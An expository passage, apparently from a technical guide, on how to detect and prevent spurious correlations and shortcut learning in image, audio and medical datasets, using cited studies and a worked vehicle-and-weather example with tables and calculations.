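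The baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. A higher score on held-out examples shows that the circumstances of collection predict the label. In the hip X-rays described earlier, facts about the examination predicted fractures better than the image did. But a good score can mislead if the metadata include legitimate evidence. When Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues audited skin images in *Data AUDIT* (2023), they left the patient's age, sex and the position of the lesion out of their ranking of suspicious attributes because these are clinically relevant.

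The classifier can also use simple measurements of the files. ASVspoof 2019 is a standard dataset for training detectors of synthetic speech. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that its genuine recordings tended to have longer silences at the start and end than the synthetic ones. Developers of speech synthesisers usually trim silence from their training data, so the synthesisers generate little of it.

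Müller and colleagues trained a small network on a single number, the length of the silence at the start of each recording. Its equal error rate was 15.12%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted as genuine equals the share of genuine recordings rejected as fake. Their stronger detectors, which were given the whole recording, had equal error rates between 5.87% and 8.33%. Silence length alone is therefore enough to achieve much of a good detector's performance, although this does not prove that the stronger detectors used it.

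Poor performance on metadata leaves open everything that nobody recorded or measured. The bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs would have passed this check.

### Predict the label from parts without the object

Unrecorded conditions may still leave traces in the input. To look for these traces, a team can train a classifier on parts of the input that cannot contain the intended cue, as Noyan did with eight pixels from the edges of each leaf photograph. The vehicle team could use a strip of sky or, if it has video, the seconds before a vehicle arrives and clips of the same length from the empty scenes.

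The part should have the same shape and position in every picture. If the team blacked out each vehicle along its outline, the black shape would reveal the vehicle. Even a strip from the edge may include a shadow, tyre tracks or dust from the road. The team should look at the strips that the classifier labels most confidently, and rerun the whole procedure with shuffled labels to check that the score falls to chance.

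If the classifier still succeeds, something outside the object predicts the label. Whether this is a problem depends on the task. Vehicles are usually on roads, so a strip showing a road is real evidence of a vehicle in many places. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if the task were to classify birds by habitat instead of by their own features, the background would be relevant and the bird spurious. One way to separate a useful background from a recording condition is to compare pictures of the same place with and without a vehicle. Both show the road, so any remaining success must come from something else, such as the light.

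Silence in speech recordings is a harder case because it may be a legitimate cue for detecting fakes. Müller and colleagues note that it contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a synthesiser probably cannot imitate perfectly. They object only to the difference in the length of silence between genuine and fake recordings, and recommend distributing silence evenly between the two.

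Separating silence from speech is also not straightforward. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) trimmed the start and end of each recording where the sound was more than 40 decibels below the recording's loudest point. This left some silence, but stricter limits of 20 or 15 decibels may also have removed quiet speech. They kept a recording whole if trimming would have left less than half a second. In a collection of recordings of public figures, this exception applied to 4.70% of genuine recordings and 1.76% of fakes at the strictest limit, so the trimming treated the two classes slightly differently.

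A classifier given only the background cannot detect a condition that affects only the object, so its failure to predict the label does not rule out a shortcut in the object's pixels. For example, if the photographers used a flash only for vehicles, it would brighten a nearby van but hardly change the sky, so the strip of sky would look normal. If the strip does reveal the weather, cropping the images to the vehicle may not remove the correlation, because sunshine falls on the vehicle too.

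### Try to recognise the source

When a dataset combines several sources, the team can train a classifier to recognise the source of each input. For a game they called "Name That Dataset", Torralba and Efros (2011, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*) trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 popular collections, most of them intended to be as varied as possible. The classifier identified the correct collection 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy kept rising with more training images.

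Because the collections had different purposes, Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars cropped from five of them. The classifier still identified the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Judging by the cars that were easiest to classify, this may be because one collection mostly showed cars from the side and another had many racing cars. The collections also differed in their pictures without the target object. When Torralba and Efros tested car and person detectors on such pictures from all the collections, instead of only the detector's own, performance fell by about 20% for three popular collections.

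*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game with three much larger collections from the web (YFCC, CC and DataComp). A modern network trained on a million images from each was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers who could browse labelled examples averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three random sets from a single collection. A network could memorise which training images belonged to which set, but it did no better than chance on new images.

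They then retrained the network on damaged images to test whether it relied on traces of file processing. It still scored 78.1% after heavy blurring and 68.4% when the images were reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, so they concluded that it used more than such traces. What it had learned also helped somewhat with recognising objects, which supports this conclusion.

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) instead attribute the high score to differences in the original image sizes of the three collections, which leave traces after resizing, as in GenImage. To test this, they gave three trained networks artificial textures with no recognisable content. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the 100-pixel textures to DataComp, which has many images of about that size, and about half of the 640-pixel textures to CC, where that size is common.

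This is good evidence that the networks used image size, but it does not show that size explains most of the accuracy. When Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank the images to 112 pixels and then enlarged them, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%, still twice the rate for guessing. Networks they trained on only the detail that resizing removes scored 88% to 89%, but that detail includes the edges of objects, which are part of the images' content.

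To measure differences in content alone, they sorted the output of DINOv2, a network trained to represent images without labels, into three clusters. The best possible matching of clusters to collections gave 46.95% accuracy, from which they concluded that the collections differ little in content. But one of their own checks shows that clustering can miss real differences. They enlarged one collection's images with software that adds detail, then tried to separate the new versions from the originals. Clustering scored 50.01%, no better than guessing, while a simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 output scored 76.61%. Clustering could miss a difference in content in the same way.

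For an audit, the trained classifier is the more useful tool, because ordinary training can exploit any visible difference, whether in content or in file processing. A high score shows that the sources are recognisable, but this matters for shortcuts only if the sources also have different mixes of labels. A low score may only mean that the classifier was too weak. Liu and He's network reached only 43.2% when trained on 10,000 images per collection without random alterations.

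### Is the condition visible, or only the label?

The same method works for any recorded condition, such as the camera or the year, but it can seem to detect a condition that left no trace in the images. Pavlak and colleagues left their skin images unchanged and marked some as having an artefact that did not exist, more often when the lesion was malignant. Networks then predicted these marks better than chance because they could recognise malignant lesions.

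The remedy is to test within each label. In the vehicle project, the team would train one network to recognise the weather using only pictures with vehicles, and another using only empty scenes. If both succeed, the weather itself is visible in the pictures. When Pavlak and colleagues controlled for the label this way, the invented artefact could no longer be detected, but real ones still could unless they were extremely faint.

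Drenkow and colleagues warn against this correction when the input influences the label, because the label may then be a collider, like the editor's choice of photographs. In intensive care, for example, injury and disease can both cause death, so looking only at patients who died would create an association between the two causes. A photograph does not cause a vehicle to be there, so the correction is safe for the vehicle project.

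Their audit ranks each attribute by its *utility*, the mutual information between attribute and label, and its *detectability*, the mutual information between the attribute and a network's prediction of it. Both are adjusted for chance and for the variety of values. These are the results for ISIC 2019, where the label was "malignant" or "benign":

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
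| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Position on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size are the most likely shortcuts, although the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. Skin colour was easier to detect than age but did not help predict the label.

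Even an attribute with a utility of only 0.05 may do damage. To estimate how much, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, varied its utility, and tested the trained models with the association reversed. When the mark's utility matched those of the main suspected attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. They describe this as an approximate worst case, since a real attribute may be harder to see and its association may never reverse completely.

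The ranking seems to predict harm reasonably well. When Pavlak and colleagues compared artificial artefacts with the same utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger losses (rank correlations between 0.716 and 0.800). But related attributes are hard to separate. In medical notes that Drenkow and colleagues audited for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had more utility than the patient's sex in two of three tasks, but the two attributes overlap because all the patients in obstetrics and gynaecology were women.

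### Compare a random split with a grouped split

The last check uses a quick version of the intended model. The team trains it once with a random split and once with a grouped split, then compares the scores. Suppose the 1,000 vehicle photographs come from 40 sessions of 25 pictures each:

| | Sunny sessions | Cloudy sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 19 | 1 |
| No vehicle | 1 | 19 |

If the team trains on a random 80% of the pictures, each test picture has about 19 others from its own session in the training set. A model that recognises sessions, perhaps by a particular field or dust on the lens, could score close to 100%. If the team held out whole sessions instead, the model would have no pictures from those sessions to match, and its score would fall to about 50%. That drop would show that the model had relied on recognising sessions.

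The brightness rule would be as accurate on held-out sessions as on a random split, because most sessions follow the usual pattern. If the team holds out each session in turn, the rule is right on 38 of the 40, or 95%.

This happened with ASVspoof. Elabid and Arar report that no speaker appears in more than one of its training, development and evaluation sets, and that 11 of the 13 kinds of fake in the evaluation set use methods absent from training. The length of the silence still predicted the label. In tests by Müller and colleagues, it predicted the label even better on the evaluation set (an error rate of 15.12%) than on the development set (31.09%), where the kinds of fake were the same as in training.

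The team should therefore cross-tabulate weather and label in the held-out groups before trusting the result. It could instead hold out the two exceptional sessions, on which the brightness rule would score 0%. However, that test depends on just two days, and removing those sessions leaves the training set fully confounded, so the model may rely more on brightness.

A large gap can have causes other than a shortcut. New sites may have different kinds of vehicle, which would lower the score. A grouped split may also leave fewer pictures for training, so the team should use the same number in both versions.

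### Choosing the groups

Sessions, devices and sites are often nested. Suppose the 40 sessions took place at four sites, each with its own two cameras, and each camera recorded five sessions. The team should hold out whatever will be new when people use the model. If the same cameras will stay at the same sites, it should hold out sessions. If the model will go to other sites, it should hold out whole sites, which also removes their cameras and sessions from training.

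Trying every level can help to locate a problem. Imagine these average scores from models trained on equal numbers of pictures:

| Held out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random photographs | 96% |
| Whole sessions | 94% |
| Whole cameras | 93% |
| Whole sites | 78% |

The large drop at the last step points to something that both cameras at a site share, such as the landscape. The average covers only four sites, and their scores may differ widely. Scores of 92%, 90%, 88% and 42% would also average 78%, and the site with 42% would deserve a closer look.

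If the photographers carry cameras between sites, the groups are no longer nested, and holding out a site leaves pictures from its cameras in the training set. To test on both a new site and a new camera, the team has to remove every training picture that shares a site or a camera with the test set. If the dataset is small, this can leave few pictures for training.

Some datasets can't be usefully split by group. In the block-design EEG recordings, holding out a block would remove all of that person's training examples for its class, and holding out a whole person is a weak test for the reason given earlier.

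## How can one tell that a trained model relies on the recording condition?

The most direct test is to change the recording condition, keep the object the same, and count how many of the model's answers change. The checks in the previous section cannot replace this test, because a model may ignore a correlation in its training data.

### Why finding the condition inside a model is not enough

A *probe* is a simple linear classifier that predicts a condition from a network's last internal layer, like the one Stojnić and colleagues used to predict metadata. If the probe succeeds, the network *encodes* the condition. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that image networks systematically encode camera settings and file processing, but that how much these affect the networks' predictions depends on how closely they correlate with the labels.

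Suppose the last layer of a vehicle model contains two numbers, one for whether a vehicle is present and one for brightness, and the final step multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 0. A probe could recover the weather perfectly from this layer, even though the weather has no effect on the model's answer.

Achara and colleagues found something similar in networks that detect fluid around the lungs. In one training set, sex and diagnosis were almost fully confounded, and the two rare combinations of sex and diagnosis had only 25 X-rays each out of 10,000. In another, all four combinations were equally common. A probe for the patient's sex had an AUC of 0.924 on the network trained on the first set and 0.909 on the network trained on the second, though the second network was far more accurate on its worst combination. With another type of network, the difference in AUC was larger (0.877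 against 0.758). How strongly a network encodes an attribute therefore sometimes reflects the association in the training data, but it is a poor measure of how much the network relies on that attribute.

### Changing the condition and keeping the object

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, directly measured how much a model relies on a misleading signal, such as a hospital tag. They started with images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the class associated with it. They then added the signal and scored the model by the share of these images it now assigned to that class. In their experiments, they counted a model as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

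The vehicle team could photograph 100 vehicles from a fixed camera, once in sun and once under cloud. The brightness rule would change its answer on all 100 pairs. A real model might give these answers:

| | "Vehicle" under cloud | "No vehicle" under cloud |
|---|---|---|
| "Vehicle" in sun | 62 | 30 |
| "No vehicle" in sun | 4 | 4 |

The answer changed for 34 vehicles, 30 in one direction and 4 in the other. If the weather made no difference, both directions would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur about six times in a million. The four changes show that answers also vary for other reasons, such as a branch that has moved. One could estimate how often this happens by taking a second sunny photograph of each vehicle.

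The model might also miss vehicles under cloud because they stand out less. The team can check this by photographing empty scenes in sun and under cloud. A model that relies on brightness will raise more false alarms in sun, whereas one that only has trouble with dim vehicles will not.

Photographing each scene twice, once under each condition, is the most faithful method, because real sunshine changes shadows and colours as well as brightness. But it is slow, and objects such as vans may move between visits. Reprocessing the same image is better for conditions that arise after capture. For example, to test a detector of generated images, a team can save one uncompressed picture as both a JPEG and a PNG, so that only the file format differs.

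Editing is often the only option for images that already exist. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse photographs and tested two classifiers on the edited images. The classifier that used the tag became much less confident, while a deep network trained for the same task gave virtually the same output. But an edit only tests whether a model relies on the features it changes. Darkening every pixel leaves the shadows in place, for example, so this test could miss a model that recognises sunny days by their shadows.

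### What editing adds to the picture

Edits can also change a model's answers by making the picture look unnatural. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet's answers shifted towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which resemble a picture with black squares in it. The answers changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, and had little to do with the picture's content once a quarter of it was gone.

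Training the ResNet on pictures with half their patches blacked out reduced this effect. Vision transformers process an image as a set of separate patches, so they can skip the missing ones, which largely avoided the effect.

Another solution is to make the same kind of edit in both versions. *Noise or Signal* (2020) pastes each object onto a background that matches its class and onto a random one. Both versions contain the marks of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the background. One classifier scored 89.9% with matching backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. Across classifiers, the difference ranged from 6.0 to 22.0 percentage points. The vehicle team could likewise replace each sky with a different sunny sky in one copy and a cloudy sky in the other.

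If a test requires part of the image to be masked, the team can repeat it with different fills. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds. A result that holds for all three is unlikely to come from the fill.

### Accuracy in each cell

If the team can't make pairs, it can compare accuracy across the four combinations of label and weather. The X-ray network that Achara and colleagues trained on the almost fully confounded data had a balanced accuracy (the average over the two labels) of 65.6%, but its accuracy on the worst combination was only 25.9%.

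The difficulty is that the most informative cells are usually the smallest. A random test set of 200 vehicle photographs has about five cloudy vehicles. Suppose the model gets 60% of a cell right:

| Photographs in the cell | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 15% to 95% |
| 50 | 30 | 45% to 74% |
| 500 | 300 | 56% to 64% |

Five photographs are enough to detect the pure brightness rule, which would get all of them wrong, but not to reliably detect a model that relies only partly on brightness. Even the vehicle rule, which is right 90% of the time in every cell, would by chance get three or fewer out of five about 8% of the time. With two minority cells of five, the chance that at least one scores this low is about 16%, so the lowest score among several small cells tends to exaggerate the problem.

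The team can test on all 25 cloudy vehicles by training five times and holding out a different fifth of the data each time. If the models classify 15 of the 25 correctly, the interval narrows to 39–79%, but the result then describes five models instead of one. Photographing more vehicles under cloud would be better.

### Shortcut testing

A difference between cells can have causes other than a shortcut, and some conditions, such as a patient's age, cannot be changed while keeping the disease the same. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) therefore vary how strongly the model encodes the condition and observe how its errors change.

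They give a network two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the patient's age. During training, they multiply the age output's influence on the shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one less strongly. They trained 125 models to detect fluid around the lungs, using 25 factors with five random starts each. A probe then measured how well each model encoded age. The probe's average error could range from about 6.4 years, for a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, for always guessing the mean.

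To measure how much the model's errors depended on age, Brown and colleagues fitted a curve relating its positive answers to age, separately for patients with and without the disease. Their measure, separation, is the average size of the two slopes in log-odds per year. A separation of 0.0384 corresponds to the odds of a positive answer changing by a factor of e^0.384, or about 1.47, over ten years.

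They repeated the experiment with three versions of the training data. A negative correlation in the table is the sign of a shortcut, because it means that models that encoded age less had errors that depended less on age.

| Training data | Correlation between probe error and separation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original (3-year gap in mean age between the classes) | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased (11-year gap) | −0.668 | Below 0.001 |
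| Balanced | 0.116 | 0.22 |

The method gave the expected result when the researchers strengthened or removed the association. The results also confirmed that encoding alone is a poor guide to reliance. Among models with a probe error of about nine years, the average separation was 0.0384 for the biased data and 0.0016 for the balanced data.

Brown and colleagues also studied a skin model that missed acne more often in older patients. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, but changing how strongly the model encoded age had no significant effect on separation. They concluded that a shortcut was probably not responsible. The cause might instead be that acne looks different in older patients, for example. Their conclusion is uncertain, however, because the correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.075), close to the −0.224 that they counted as a shortcut in the X-rays.

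The vehicle team could use shortcut testing by adding an output for the weather, but taking pairs of photographs would be simpler. Shortcut testing shows whether a way of training tends to produce a shortcut, but it doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does in the specific model a team wants to use. It can also mislead if the factors barely change the encoding or if some groups of patients are small.

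### Tests on data from elsewhere

An external test covers conditions that nobody thought to record, but a fall in accuracy can also come from unfamiliar vehicles, a worse camera or a different idea of what counts as a vehicle. Breaking the result down by cell helps to separate these causes. Suppose two models both fall from 95% to 75% on new data with equal numbers in every cell:

| New photographs | Model A | Model B |
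|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, sunny | 95% | 75% |
| Vehicle, cloudy | 55% | 75% |
| No vehicle, sunny | 55% | 75% |
| No vehicle, cloudy | 95% | 75% |

Model A fails where the weather conflicts with the label, so it probably relies on the weather. Model B's errors are unrelated to the weather, though they could still come from another shortcut. If accuracy does not fall, the new data may contain the same correlation as the training data, as held-out groups can in a grouped split.

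### Attribution maps

The saliency map that revealed the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs is an attribution map. Such maps seem well suited to finding shortcuts, because the user does not have to guess in advance what the shortcut might be. There are several ways to compute them, and they measure different things.

Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* explains two saliency methods. Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and records how much the model's answer changes. A gradient map calculates how the model's score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, which is much faster because it covers all the pixels at once. Lapuschkin and colleagues use a third method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and divides the score among the pixels so that their shares add up to the full score.

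An input's gradient and its contribution to the score can rank inputs differently, even in a model with two inputs. Suppose the score is 2 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second, and the inputs are 1 and 6. The gradients are 2 and 0.5, so the first input looks more important. But it contributes only 2 to the score, while the second contributes 3.

Each map describes one answer, so a few sensible maps cannot show that a model always avoids a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* makes this point when describing the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues developed to examine a whole dataset. They compute a map for every picture and use a clustering algorithm to group similar maps. The horse pictures formed four groups. The maps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other parts of the riding scene in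 another, and the source tag in the remaining two, one containing upright pictures and the other wide ones.

The method also found a shortcut in the deep network that did not use the tag. This network recognised some aeroplanes by the mostly plain blue padding that made their pictures square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

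### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The source tag was easy to recognise once a map highlighted it. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps also reveal less obvious signals. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and tied one class to a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then scored how similar each map was to an ideal map that marked only the added signal, with 1 meaning identical.

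Four kinds of gradient-based map scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the tag on hand X-rays, but maps from normal networks, which did not use the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. So a map that highlights a tag is weak evidence that the model relies on it. None of the four kinds of map reliably revealed the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants knew which signals to look for.

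| Explanation shown for a model with a shortcut | Median, signals unknown | Median, signals known |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient-based map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Test of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The last method measures how strongly a concept the user names, such as "stripes", affects the model's answers. Only people who had this test and knew the signals rejected the model. The maps seem to have made people a little warier of the model, but not enough to reject it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a way to compare kinds of explanation and argues that some may be effective at detecting unknown correlations. But a person would still have to recognise what the explanation was showing, which the participants had trouble doing.

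### Why lighting is a hard case

A map of where a model finds its evidence may not reveal that the model relies on lighting, because lighting affects the whole picture, including the object. Suppose a model averages the values of 10,000 pixels and answers "vehicle" if the result is high enough. Every pixel has the same weight, so the gradient map is a uniform grey. A map that divides the score among the pixels could be worse. If a white van has pixel values of 250 and its surroundings 125, each pixel of the van contributes twice as much to the score as a pixel elsewhere. The van would stand out on the map, and the team might conclude that the model had learned to find vehicles when it only measures brightness.

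Google PAIR gives a similar example with a model that tells cats from dogs by their colour. The model's maps highlight the animals' faces and bodies, which looks reassuring.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, measured the problem with photographs of birds. They assigned the labels at random, so that the species could not predict the label, and then altered the pictures that had one of the two labels, using changes such as blur, a watermark, or a shift in brightness or hue. A network with near-perfect accuracy had to be using the alteration, so a correct map should have given the altered region nearly all the credit. None of the five kinds of map did so consistently. The best, SHAP, gave an average of 69% of the credit to regions that covered 40% of the picture. If an alteration covers the whole picture, every map scores 100%,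 because the altered region includes every pixel.

Maps were also better at revealing a model's reliance on a watermark's presence than on its absence. This is a problem for weather too, because a model may answer "no vehicle" when there are no sharp shadows. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers first train a model that is certain to use a known shortcut and check whether their maps reveal it. If the vehicle team's maps could not reveal a deliberate brightness shortcut, clean maps from its real model would be little evidence that the model does not use brightness.

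### Comparing the maps of three models

OSCAR, the method by Achara and colleagues, replaces visual inspection with a statistical comparison of three models. The first is the model under test, the second predicts the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, and the third is trained for the original task on data in which the attribute and the label are roughly balanced.

The method divides every picture into the same regions and ranks them by importance on each model's maps. It takes the median rank of each region over the test set, which gives one ranking per model. If the tested model and the attribute model rank the regions alike, the tested model may be using the attribute. But the two could also agree because any sensible model would look at the same part of the body. OSCAR therefore calculates a partial correlation, which removes the agreement that the balanced model explains:

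partial correlation = (r(T,A) − r(T,B) × r(A,B)) / √((1 − r(T,B)²) × (1 − r(A,B)²))

T is the tested model, A the attribute model, B the balanced model, and r the ordinary correlation between two models' rankings. Suppose r(T,A) is 0.6. If r(T,B) is 0.8 and r(A,B) is 0.75, the partial correlation between T and A, controlling for B, is 0, because B explains all the agreement between them. If r(T,B) is 0.4 and r(A,B) is 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.55.

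Achara and colleagues trained networks with only 25 examples in each minority cell. The partial correlation on a 16-by-16 grid was 0.96 or 0.85 for hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, depending on the type of network, and 0.91 or 0.79 for chest X-rays. As they added exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell, and the regions responsible for it in the photographs shifted from the lower face towards the hair. In the X-rays, these regions were spread widely, perhaps because breast tissue affects much of the image.

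Achara and colleagues then reduced the influence of the suspicious regions inside the face network and strengthened the regions linked to the task. Accuracy in the worst cell rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, but with a shuffled version of the map it stayed at about 21% on average. This is good evidence that the map identified regions that mattered, because it comes from an intervention and not just a correlation. On the X-rays, the same treatment raised accuracy only from 25.9% to 30.3% with one type of network and slightly lowered it with the other.

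OSCAR can detect an attribute that people cannot see, but someone must name the attribute and supply enough exceptions to train the balanced model. The pictures must also line up, so that a region shows the same part of the body in every picture. Photographs of vehicles need not line up this way, because a vehicle can appear anywhere in the frame. Sunshine may also affect every region about equally, which would leave little to rank. OSCAR's permutation test may be too lenient, because it shuffles regions individually although neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks.

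### Leaves without backgrounds

A test on PlantVillage shows how hard it is to separate the object from the way it was photographed. In *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) used 20,638 PlantVillage pictures of tomato, potato and pepper leaves in 15 classes, and tested one network on three versions of the same 3,109 pictures.

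| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 98.97% |
| Leaf alone, on black | 96.62% |
| Background alone | 23.58% |

They conclude that the network relies mostly on disease-related features of the leaf. The results suggest that it can classify pictures without the background but not without the leaf. However, they had already trained it on equal shares of original pictures, leaves on black and leaves on random backgrounds, partly to produce this behaviour. Before that step, the network scored 99.13% on original pictures, but they do not report its scores on the other two versions. The test therefore cannot show how much the network relied on the background after ordinary training, or how much the extra training helped.

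The 96.62% also does not show that the network recognises disease. As Noyan argued, cutting out the leaf does not remove the effects of the camera and the light on the leaf itself, and testing on a random split of the same collection would not reveal that a network used them.

Molhi and colleagues separate the leaf from the background by keeping pixels within fixed ranges of colour and brightness, a method they acknowledge is sensitive to lighting and to leaves that are not green. The background could therefore include brown lesions, and it still shows the outline of the leaf. They argue that comparisons are still valid because they treated every picture the same way. That would hold only if the errors were similar across classes, which is doubtful when some diseases discolour the leaf more than others.

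The network's 23.58% accuracy is well above the 6.7% expected from guessing evenly among 15 classes, and above the 15.5% it could get by always naming the largest class. It measures how a network trained on pictures with leaves responds when the leaf is missing. The accuracy of a classifier trained on backgrounds, like Noyan's eight-pixel model, measures how well the background predicts the label. The background could predict the label better than 23.58% suggests, because this network may ignore much of the information in it, and because the leaf-shaped hole, which the network never saw in training, may disrupt its answers.

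A model may rely on backgrounds even if its accuracy on backgrounds alone is low. In the two-weight model described earlier, the vehicle weight was 1.84 and the brightness weight 1.15 at training time 10. With every vehicle removed, the model's output is −1.84 + 1.15 = −0.69 in sun and −1.84 − 1.15 = −2.99 under cloud. Both are negative, so the model answers "no vehicle" every time and is right for half the pictures, no better than chance. But it still relies on brightness, which makes it miss a half-visible van under cloud.

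Molhi and colleagues report a "background bias coefficient", the drop in accuracy without the leaf divided by the original accuracy, which is (98.97 − 23.58) / 98.97 = 0.762. They take this to mean that about 76.2% of the network's predictive ability comes from the leaf. But the formula does not subtract chance accuracy. The vehicle rule, which ignores the background, would score 90% on whole pictures and 50% on backgrounds, giving a coefficient of only 0.44.

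Someone would have to photograph the same leaves again in different light to find out whether the network depends on the lighting. An easier but less complete test would be to shift the brightness and colour of each cut-out leaf to match another class, and count how many of the network's predictions change.

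## How should data be collected so that the correlation does not arise?

A team can prevent most spurious correlations by deciding, before it records anything, how to divide each recording condition among the labels. At the end of his study of PlantVillage, Noyan recommends identifying the sources of noise first, then controlling or randomising each one. The methods come from the design of experiments, a branch of statistics that Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s and 1930s, largely while working at an agricultural research station in England. His problem resembled the vehicle team's. A farmer who sows one variety of wheat at the wet end of a field and another at the dry end cannot tell from the harvest which variety is better, even by counting more plants.

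### Four ways to treat a recording condition

| Method | In the vehicle project | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold constant | Photograph only under cloud | Any link between weather and label | No evidence about sunny days |
| Cross | Photograph both labels equally often in sun and under cloud | Any link between weather and label | Conditions that nobody thought to cross |
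| Block | Photograph both labels equally often on every day | Any link between the label and things that stay the same all day | Changes during the day |
| Randomise | Draw lots for the order within each day | A systematic link between the label and things that change during the day | Chance associations, which shrink as the number of draws grows |

The team can hold constant or cross only the conditions it has identified. Blocking and randomising also protect against conditions nobody has noticed, such as the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs.

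Blocking and randomization work best together. In a typical experiment in Fisher's tradition, the experimenter divides the field into blocks, sows every variety in each block, and draws lots for the positions within it. Blocking accounts for the large differences across the field, leaving randomization to deal with the smaller ones inside each block.

### The thousand photographs, planned again

The vehicle team cannot choose the weather, but it can choose what to photograph on a given day. Suppose it works on five sunny days and five cloudy ones and takes 100 photographs a day, divided like this:

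| Each day | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 25 | 25 |
| No vehicle | 25 | 25 |

After ten days, each of the four combinations of label and weather has 250 photographs. The brightness rule is right on half of the photographs. Any rule that recognises the camera, the day or both is also right on half, because each camera recorded equal numbers of both labels on each day.

The light also changes during the day, so the team takes the 100 photographs in random order. The first 50 will then contain 25 vehicles on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. On most days they will contain between 20 and 30, so labelling every early photograph "vehicle" would be correct 40% to 60% of the time. Over ten days, these differences would largely cancel out. A stricter version is to photograph each spot twice, with and without a vehicle, and toss a coin to decide which comes first. Both labels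 then also have the same backgrounds.

The plan also needs many different vehicles, since a model trained on pictures of one white van might learn to recognise only that van.

Testing becomes easier too. If the team holds out one sunny day and one cloudy day, it has 200 test photographs from days not used in training, with 50 in every cell. A random test set of 200 from the original collection had only about five photographs of vehicles on cloudy days.

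### Why thousands of photographs from two sessions do not help

Randomising protects a dataset only in proportion to the number of things the team randomises. Suppose each session records one class, and the team draws lots to decide which sessions get which class, with equal numbers of each. Now take any property that some sessions have and others lack, such as a dusty lens. With *k* sessions of equal size, the correlation between the property and the class is zero on average, but it varies by chance with a standard deviation of:

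1 / √(*k* − 1)

Four sessions are few enough to check this by hand. If two of them have a dusty lens, there are six ways to choose the two vehicle sessions. In one, both vehicle sessions are dusty and the correlation is 1. In another, neither is dusty and the correlation is −1. In the other four, one is dusty and the correlation is 0. The average squared correlation is 2/6, or 1/3, and its square root is 1/√3, which matches the formula.

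| Sessions | Standard deviation of the correlation | Accuracy of a rule using a property with this correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 55% |

(The last column assumes that half the sessions have the property.)

The formula does not include the number of photographs. With one session of vehicles and one of empty scenes, anything that differs between the sessions identifies the label perfectly, whether the team takes 20 photographs or 20,000. If the team instead drew lots separately for each of 1,000 photographs, the standard deviation of the correlation would be about 0.03.

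The risk is greater than the table suggests, because sessions differ in many ways at once. With ten sessions, a property that half of them share has a 21% chance of a correlation with the label of at least 0.6 in either direction, which is enough for a rule based on that property to score 80%. If the sessions differ in 20 such unrelated properties, the chance that at least one reaches 0.6 is about 99%. The team would almost certainly have a strong spurious correlation but could not predict which property would cause it.

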